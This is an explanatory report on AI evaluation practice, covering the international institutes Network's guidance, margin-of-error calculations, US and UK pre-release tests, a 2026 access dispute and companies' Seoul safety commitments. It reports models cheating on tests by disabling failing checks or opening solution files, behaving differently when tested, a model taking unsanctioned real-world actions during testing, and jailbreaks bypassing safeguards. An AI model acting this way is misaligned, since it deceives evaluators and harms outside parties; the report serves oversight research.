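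The members recommend frameworks such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, so evaluators do not have to write all of the software themselves. These frameworks send questions to models, handle errors, log the results and include many public benchmarks. A shared tool removes one cause of disagreement from the pilot, in which the teams' own programs extracted final answers differently. But users still choose their own settings, and a bug in the tool could affect every institute in the same way, so comparing scores would not reveal it.

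Evaluators should try the test on small subsets before a full run. They should keep complete logs of the tested model and the judge, and record the model version, the exact code version and all settings. Without these records, others may be unable to interpret or reproduce the result.

Debugging continues throughout the run, and much of it is reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange attempts. Models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online, disabling a check they fail, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. A model may notice this without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure how often that happens.

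The provider may also be serving a faulty version of the model. To catch this, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. This is sensible, but it can make the company's figure the reference point for an outside check. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when the score is lower than the developer's will make only corrections that raise the score.

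The step-by-step advice ends with debugging. It has no separate part on analysis or reporting, and the Network puts the interpretation of results out of scope. Other steps tell evaluators to report their purpose, the reasoning effort, any sign that the model recognised the test, and the uncertainty of the results. The advice on uncertainty appears in a list of debugging problems. The members call preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before they collect data, best practice, but they mention it only in the glossary.

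Three of the points agreed in February also lack their own step: describing each evaluation separately, making the main findings readable, and considering different languages. The lack of a step on languages is odd, since all three joint exercises had tested models in several languages.

The document also leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), as well as assessments by subject experts, studies of human uplift and tests in open-ended real-world settings. Of the three joint exercises, only the pilot would fall fully within its scope. The members say many of the practices apply to agents too, and plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

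### CAISI's draft and its critics

CAISI published its own draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's consensus. According to NIST, that consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. The July document refers readers to the draft about ten times, usually for more detail.

| | CAISI's draft, January 2026 | The Network's document, July 2026 |
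|---|---|---|
| Readers | Technical staff at developers, at organisations that use AI, and at third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
| Subject | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Automated evaluations of models, using existing tests |
| Stages | Objectives and benchmarks; running; analysis and reporting | Objectives and choice of tests; running and debugging |
| Uncertainty | A separate practice on statistical analysis | One item in a list of debugging problems |
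| Sharing results | Details, transcripts and carefully qualified claims | Full logs and records of the choices made |

The American draft differs from the Network's document mainly in its third part, on analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says this part advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft classes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Network's document omits most of this advice, so its readers have to consult the draft, which only one member wrote. In early December 2026, NIST listed no final version of the draft among the centre's news.

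The Princeton researchers support the draft but want more attention to reliability. They tested 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. A company can plan around a model that always fails the same tasks, but not around an equally accurate one that fails different tasks each time. The researchers say the draft mainly treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and certainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The Network also tells evaluators to run several trials and balance the number against their budget.

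### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose an institute gives a model 100 independent tasks and the model passes 40. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.049. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, so the institute should report a pass rate of 40 per cent, plus or minus about 10 percentage points.

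A second institute tests the same model on 100 tasks of its own, and the model passes 50. For the difference between two such runs, the margin is √2 times as large:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.136

The margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 10, and the institutes have no good reason to conclude that one of them made a mistake. But they have not shown that they agree either, because the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in one direction to 24 in the other.

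Checking whether the two scores' ranges overlap also cannot settle whether the difference between them is due to chance. If the scores were 40 and 56 per cent, the ranges would be roughly 30 to 50 and 46 to 66, which overlap. But the 16-point gap is larger than the 14-point margin of error for the difference, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 100 tasks. The American draft names two sources of variation, which the Princeton University researchers summarise: the randomness of the model's answers and the selection of the tasks. With identical tasks, neither institute can have drawn an easier set. Suppose the model again passes 40 tasks in one run and 50 in the other, and that 38 tasks are the same in both. It then passes two tasks only at the first institute and 12 only at the second. The margin for the difference is

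1.96 × √(2 + 12 − (12 − 2)²/100)/100 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. The same 10-point gap is now hard to put down to chance. The institutes can find this out only if they exchange results for each task, which is a good reason to publish more than the total.

None of these margins covers differences in set-up. If a gap is larger than chance would explain, the institutes should compare prompts, token limits and logs to find the cause. A gap within the margin may also come from the set-up, but the institutes can't tell from the scores alone.

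An evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin of error. Holding back questions for the final run, as the Network advises, widens the margin. If an evaluator holds back 25 of a benchmark's 100 questions, the margin around a score of 40 per cent on those 25 grows to about 19 points. Cybench, the hacking benchmark in the joint exercises, has 40 tasks, but each institute would need roughly 1,500 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two separate runs.

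Better statistics can help a little. In a companion report, NIST AI 800-3, NIST used generalized linear mixed models to analyse results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. This standard statistical method can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### The loss of the word "safety"

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlights the word dropped from the Network's name. One reading of the change is that the members were retreating from safety. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes, and the official texts about the Network are now mostly about trust, adoption and measurement. In 2024 the members issued a joint statement on risk assessment, but by 2026 they could not agree on whether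 an evaluation should start from a risk model. Their first guidance leaves out safeguards, agents and harmful propensities, although two of the three joint exercises had dealt with safeguards or agents.

The other reading is that the members narrowed the Network to work that all ten could support. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to calculate an error margin. All ten members stayed, and the United States, which had missed the third exercise, hosted the next meeting. Much of the earlier work was already about measurement, and the members still name the risk of cyber misuse as a possible reason for an evaluation.

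The second reading explains more of what happened, though no official text gives it as the reason. Writing down only what everyone accepts also has a drawback for safety, because a network that does so will be slow to reach contested matters, such as how strong a model's safeguards should be, and each government will have to deal with those separately.

### Who follows the guidance

The Network's recommendations are voluntary, as is the American draft. The Network's members have set up no certificate or register for evaluators who adopt the recommendations, and AISI's announcement names no company or evaluator that has agreed to use them. Some evaluators may have a practical reason to do so because, as the Network notes, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

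There is better evidence that the American draft has been used. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, applied it to a test of whether language models steer home buyers towards different houses depending on their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, describes the trial. NFHA found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. It argues that without explicit guidance on civil rights at that stage, evaluators can run a test well and still miss the most important harms. It asks NIST to add tests for discrimination and to recommend what evaluators should do when they find harm.

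During the trial, NFHA's automated scoring missed invented answers and broken prompt templates, which staff discovered only by checking the raw data by hand. NFHA also warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which would break the test, and recommends that evaluators document a plan for replacing it.

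## Testing before release by the United States and Britain, and the access dispute of 2026

The Network's guidance covers how to test models, but each institute depends on agreements with individual companies for access to them. In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes used such agreements to test an unreleased model together for the first time.

In an earlier, simpler arrangement in June 2024, the British institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, argues that the British testers probably had only very shallow access, so they could have missed dangerous abilities.

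### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of the model on 22 October 2024. Staff from both institutes had tested it for a limited period beforehand and had given the company their findings. The public had to wait until 19 November, four weeks after the release, for US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time.)

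The exercise covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. In biology, only the American results are public, because the British institute chose not to publish its own.

Both institutes set the model questions and gave it tasks to carry out as an agent with software tools. Specialists also watched it work, and machine-learning experts tried to jailbreak it. According to the institutes' full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed any prompts or environments that were limiting the model's performance before running the full set. They still found a few bugs at the end. For example, the British team's agent had sometimes submitted the right answer in the wrong format, and the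 team counted those answers as correct.

The American institute tested the model on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research. The model did much worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but about as well at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored well below the experts on its own but slightly above them with Python and some standard bioinformatics software. None of the questions dealt directly with biological weapons.

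The British institute tested hacking with 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly to make them less likely to appear in the model's training data. On the 14 that experts rated at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, the new model solved 36 per cent within ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent. The American institute used Cybench's 40 tasks, of which the new model solved 32.5 per cent and the best comparison model 35 per cent. The new model did better on one test and worse on the other, each time by about one task, which suggests that the upgrade had changed little.

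British testers also measured how much human help the model needed on tasks it had failed alone. They gave it hints, or edited its actions when it got stuck. A real attacker would do the same, and testing the model alone is a poor way to predict how well the two would perform together.

Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most of the American tests. The British team, which also used its own jailbreaks, could routinely bypass the safeguards. The institutes noted that a company may have other defences against misuse, so these results could not establish how risky the model was.

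The testers also acknowledged the limits of their work. They had little time, and users would probably find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost. They had also tuned their agents mainly to Claude models, which made them less likely to miss a real jump in ability but made small differences from OpenAI's models hard to trust. They warned against treating the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

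### OpenAI's o1

The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. This time the institutes did not test safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute on hacking, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it on biology.

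The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but said a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results.

The table gives scores from both exercises in per cent. In the machine-learning test, 0 means the agent did not improve the model it was working on, and 100 means it matched the best human improvement.

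| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks | United States | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | United Kingdom | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models | United States | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering | United Kingdom | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning | United Kingdom | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

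o1 scored 10 points higher than the next best model on the American hacking tasks, but 10 points lower than the best model on the British ones. This was partly because o1 was good at cryptography, and it solved three cryptography tasks in the American set that no other model completed. Either score alone would have given a misleading picture of how o1's hacking ability compared with that of the other models.

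The table's machine-learning scores for the two exercises appear inconsistent. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57 per cent in the first exercise and was among the comparison models in the second, yet the best of those scored only 49 per cent. The American institute may have changed its set-up in the weeks between, or left Sonnet out of that comparison. If the set-up was the reason, the change lowered Sonnet's score by at least 8 points, almost as much as the model's lead over its rivals in the first exercise.

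### Access by agreement

Companies can benefit from these tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes, under separate agreements with the company, tried to break several versions of its jailbreak filter before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic used the government experts' findings to strengthen the filter, and the two governments got an early look at the models.

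But such an agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it to, and AISI has no legal power to fall back on. The American government has more leverage, because the leading companies are on its territory. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The Department of Commerce was concerned that people could bypass the models' guardrails.

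It had also become hard to tell whether the government was asking companies to cooperate or ordering them to. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

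### The American framework of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. President Trump had ordered officials in June to draft it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from the June order and from people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) compiles the reported terms.

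A company can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several agencies review the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log all access in detail. Even the company's employees would have only limited use of it. This limit matters because a company can run a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

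The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified, so a company might not be able to see why its model is covered.

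Smaller companies object that a handful of large firms were present when officials discussed the rules. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers some paperwork, but some developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The apparent exemption also covers the Chinese open models that most worry US officials.

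Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since companies could train their models on them, but it is harder to see why the definitions and deadlines need to be secret.

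### How Britain lost access and regained it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 after American organisations, but not AISI, had tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, that summer. That evaluation became notorious because the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

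Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, is meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic said that these partners were all American organisations for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. British testers were therefore in the same position as every other foreign organisation.

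At that point the dispute involved only Anthropic. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, although OpenAI put that model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office said in response to the news about Mythos that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

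On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Trump had met the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. That same day, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) takes the request to cover these releases and describes it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had kept a model from AISI.

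A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also claimed priority "because they're American companies", and the official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier fits that policy only if American officials had already finished testing it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of stronger models after a series of incidents, so the security reason was not just a pretext.

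AISI said little publicly, though its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos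 5.1, for longer, since its launch on 1 September.

Politico and Reuters described the White House's action as a request, while Butcher called it an order and a ban. The difference may have been small in practice, because Anthropic had already faced one export restriction that year and had good reason to treat a request from the same government as an instruction.

### Should one country test first?

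The security argument for an American head start is strongest for models that are good at hacking. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the software's owners need time to fix them, and anyone with early access to the model could leak the flaws it finds. A government is also responsible for its own networks first. American testers can draw on specialists from the NSA, as they did for o1, and may use classified information that they cannot easily share even with an ally.

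This justifies a short delay better than it justifies excluding Britain. AISI exists to find the same flaws, and Britain also has networks to repair. A British testing institute is also not obviously the most likely place for a leak. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a model is already exposed before any government tests it. AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5 gives some reason for caution, because the testers had allowed the model internet access and it caused trouble outside the test. But American testing has had accidents too. Nolan reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all breached other companies' systems during safety tests.

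The argument from jurisdiction is simpler. The companies are American and subject to American law, and the US government will get much of the blame if one of their models causes a disaster. Two governments with equal claims could also make conflicting demands on a company a week before launch. If the tests cannot run at the same time, one government has to go first.

The American and British reviews can run at the same time, as they did in 2024. Running them one after the other leaves AISI less time. If a company submits a model 30 days before launch and both institutes start at once, each has 30 days. If the American review goes first and takes 20 days, AISI has ten left. If it takes all 30, AISI begins on launch day unless the company postpones the release. Both institutes said in 2024 that more time would have produced firmer conclusions. A late start also makes the findings less useful,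 since Anthropic could use the testers' findings about its jailbreak filter only because it received them before release.

A second tester also finds different things. Without Britain's part in the o1 exercise, the published evidence on hacking would have shown o1 ahead of its rivals. The results on AISI's private tasks were less favourable to o1, though neither set of tasks was wrong.

AISI's access also depends on goodwill, which in 2026 turned out to include the White House's as well as the companies'. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not rely on early access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted providers and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. New British legislation could help with companies that are merely reluctant, for instance by making testing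 a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and a company selling there could not obey both governments if the United States forbade the testing that Britain required.

On balance, the case for a brief American head start on the most capable hacking models is reasonable, provided the head start has a fixed end. The request, as reported, had no fixed end. AISI had to wait until the American review was over, and the rules for that review were private.

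### Accepting another country's results

In many industries, countries avoid duplicate testing through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's test results. A similar arrangement for AI would have made the dispute less important, because AISI could have relied on American results while it waited.

Neither country had an arrangement to accept the other's test results in place of its own. The White House wanted American testing to come before British testing, but that would not have made one a substitute for the other. To rely on an American all-clear, Britain would have needed to know which version of the model the Americans had tested, with what tools and budget, and what result they would have considered unacceptable. The standards in the August framework are private. The two institutes did publish their methods in 2024, but they explicitly declined to judge whether a model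 was fit for release, so there was no pass or fail result for anyone else to accept.

By September 2026 both countries had also agreed, through the Network, on much of how to run a test, but this did not help AISI because the dispute was over who could have access to the model. The two governments also remain far apart on regulation. Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump maintains that American developers should largely police themselves, the approach behind the White House accord that companies signed in September 2026.

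Sharing evidence is a more modest goal, and the institutes have done it since June 2024. If American reviewers gave AISI their transcripts and results for each task, AISI could check the work and spend its remaining days on tests that nobody had run yet. The main obstacle would be classified tests, which the reviewers could share only with people who have the right clearance.

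## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and who kept them

Companies' promises about their own testing are voluntary, like the access they give AISI. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations signed, nearly all of them companies. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

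### What the companies promised

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered promises under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Each company promises to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds. It also promises to explain how it chooses safeguards and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to keep investing in its ability to meet these commitments. The strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

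Under the second outcome, accountability, a company agrees to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five promises. Under the third, transparency, it agrees to publish how it is carrying out the commitments and to explain how governments, academics and others take part in assessing its models.

The signatories kept a good deal of discretion. They must assess risks before deploying a model, but before and during training they need to do so only "as appropriate". The same phrase qualifies their commitments to use outside evaluations, involve governments in setting thresholds, and share confidential details with governments. Companies may continue with a risky model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so each company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold that the company set. They may withhold information if releasing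 it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They must also explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company can meet this commitment by stating that it involves none.

The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind is still committed to having a framework but may have no model to apply it to. Companies may also change their approach, including their thresholds, if they announce the change and give reasons.

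Even so, the Seoul commitments went further than the promises seven American companies made to President Biden in July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains eight promises: to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, help outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. None involved a danger threshold, a published framework or a refusal to release a model. The Seoul text repeats all eight as "current best practices" and adds the thresholds.

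Nobody had arranged to monitor the White House promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the sixteen eventual signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to say little about security, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that scored zero was protecting its weights without disclosing it or doing nothing.

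### Who published a framework

Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories. These included three from China (the third is Zhipu AI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added new names on 7 February 2025. The deadline came three days later, when the Paris summit opened.

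*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives the date of every public version of the frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that have not published a framework.

| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver (17 June), Magic (2 July) |
| In the last eight days before the deadline | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February), xAI (10 February, a draft) |
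| After the deadline | Cohere (11 February), Nvidia (17 February) |
| None | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the twenty companies met the deadline, two were late and eight did not publish at all. Calling Cohere late is a little harsh, since its framework appeared on the summit's second day. Counting xAI among the ten is generous, because it did not publish a final version until August. IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge.

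METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and Zhu found the same twelve in September 2026, so the other eight had still not published one. Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had never issued a second version. The commitments had not lapsed, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from November, still cites them as the developers' joint promises.

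*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In a survey the paper cites, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

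### What most frameworks contain, and what few do

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
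| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The gaps are mostly in the parts that could prevent a company from releasing a model. Thresholds and the promise to stop when safeguards fall short are the core of the Seoul text, but several companies published frameworks without one or the other. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine elements. In February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development.

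A framework can also include an element without committing the company to much. METR credits xAI with thresholds based on a passage about thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the twelve a median score of 18 per cent and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. "As appropriate" also qualifies much of the Seoul text.

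Eleven frameworks, all but Cohere's, cover biological or chemical weapons. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Most of these harms are not among the severe risks that the signatories had agreed to focus on. About half of the frameworks cover AI that automates AI research, and only two, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, include manipulation or persuasion.

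### Changes without explanations

The signatories had promised to publicly explain any change of approach. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven companies' commitments and found 306 cases of a company materially changing an existing commitment. In 75 per cent of them, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the 75 per cent share falls to just under half.

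Most companies published some account of their revisions, but these accounts omitted 30 per cent of the material changes and only partly identified another 34 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul text. The percentages are approximate, because language models did much of the classification and no one classified the changes independently of Zhu.

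Meta narrowed the scope of its framework with a small change in wording. By late March 2025, the company had replaced the February file with one that had the same version number but left out the words "match or" from the description of the models it covered. The framework therefore no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones, although the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes them.

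xAI had one of the few thresholds that an outsider could check. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. That is a low bar, but a clear one. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general procedure for deciding whether risks are acceptable, although the signatories had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

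### Who checked, and what the next summits discussed

The Seoul commitments do not make anyone responsible for checking whether companies keep them. Governments already had reason to want such checks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test models before release, but that three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to Politico. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, DSIT said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

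There is no sign that either sponsoring government or either of the next two summits examined whether companies had complied, but outsiders did. Even *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, relies on a civil society tracker for its account of the deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no detailed information on its safety tests for over a month, TIME reported. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) adds that the company did not answer when asked whether AISI had tested the model. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The Seoul commitments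 require transparency but set no deadline for it, so the dispute cannot be settled from their wording, and Google missed no date that it had agreed to. Still, test results that arrive a month after release are of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

The Paris summit opened on the day of the deadline and was the obvious place to take stock, but speakers there emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. Wilhelm (2025) concluded in *AI Policy Corner* that the future of the Seoul standards was an open question. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had co-sponsored the standards, signed the Paris declaration (DGA Group, *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape*, 2026).

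At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading companies made two new voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help policymakers study the effects on jobs and skills, and they would strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The Network's joint exercises had shown that such testing was weak. Neither commitment concerns thresholds or stopping. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that people had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

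The summits gained support as their subject widened. The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, which covers safeguards as well as access to AI and its use in health care and education. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, traces the shift from existential risk at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. A host seeking 88 signatures has little reason to start with which companies missed a deadline, and the American delegation had made clear that it did not want centralised oversight of AI.

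Companies have continued to sign new pledges. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, all Seoul signatories, had agreed to ten principles for "responsible development" after a meeting with King Charles III.

### Did Seoul spread the practice?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such commitments are empty because AI companies write the standards, judge their own compliance and decide what the findings mean. The Seoul text largely supports this. Its defenders can reply that it spread a practice from three companies to twelve.

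METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments, so those policies cannot be credited to the commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the commitments as drawing on the three companies' policies. It is also doubtful that the commitments prompted Magic's framework, because Magic published it seven months before the British government added the later signatories to its list.

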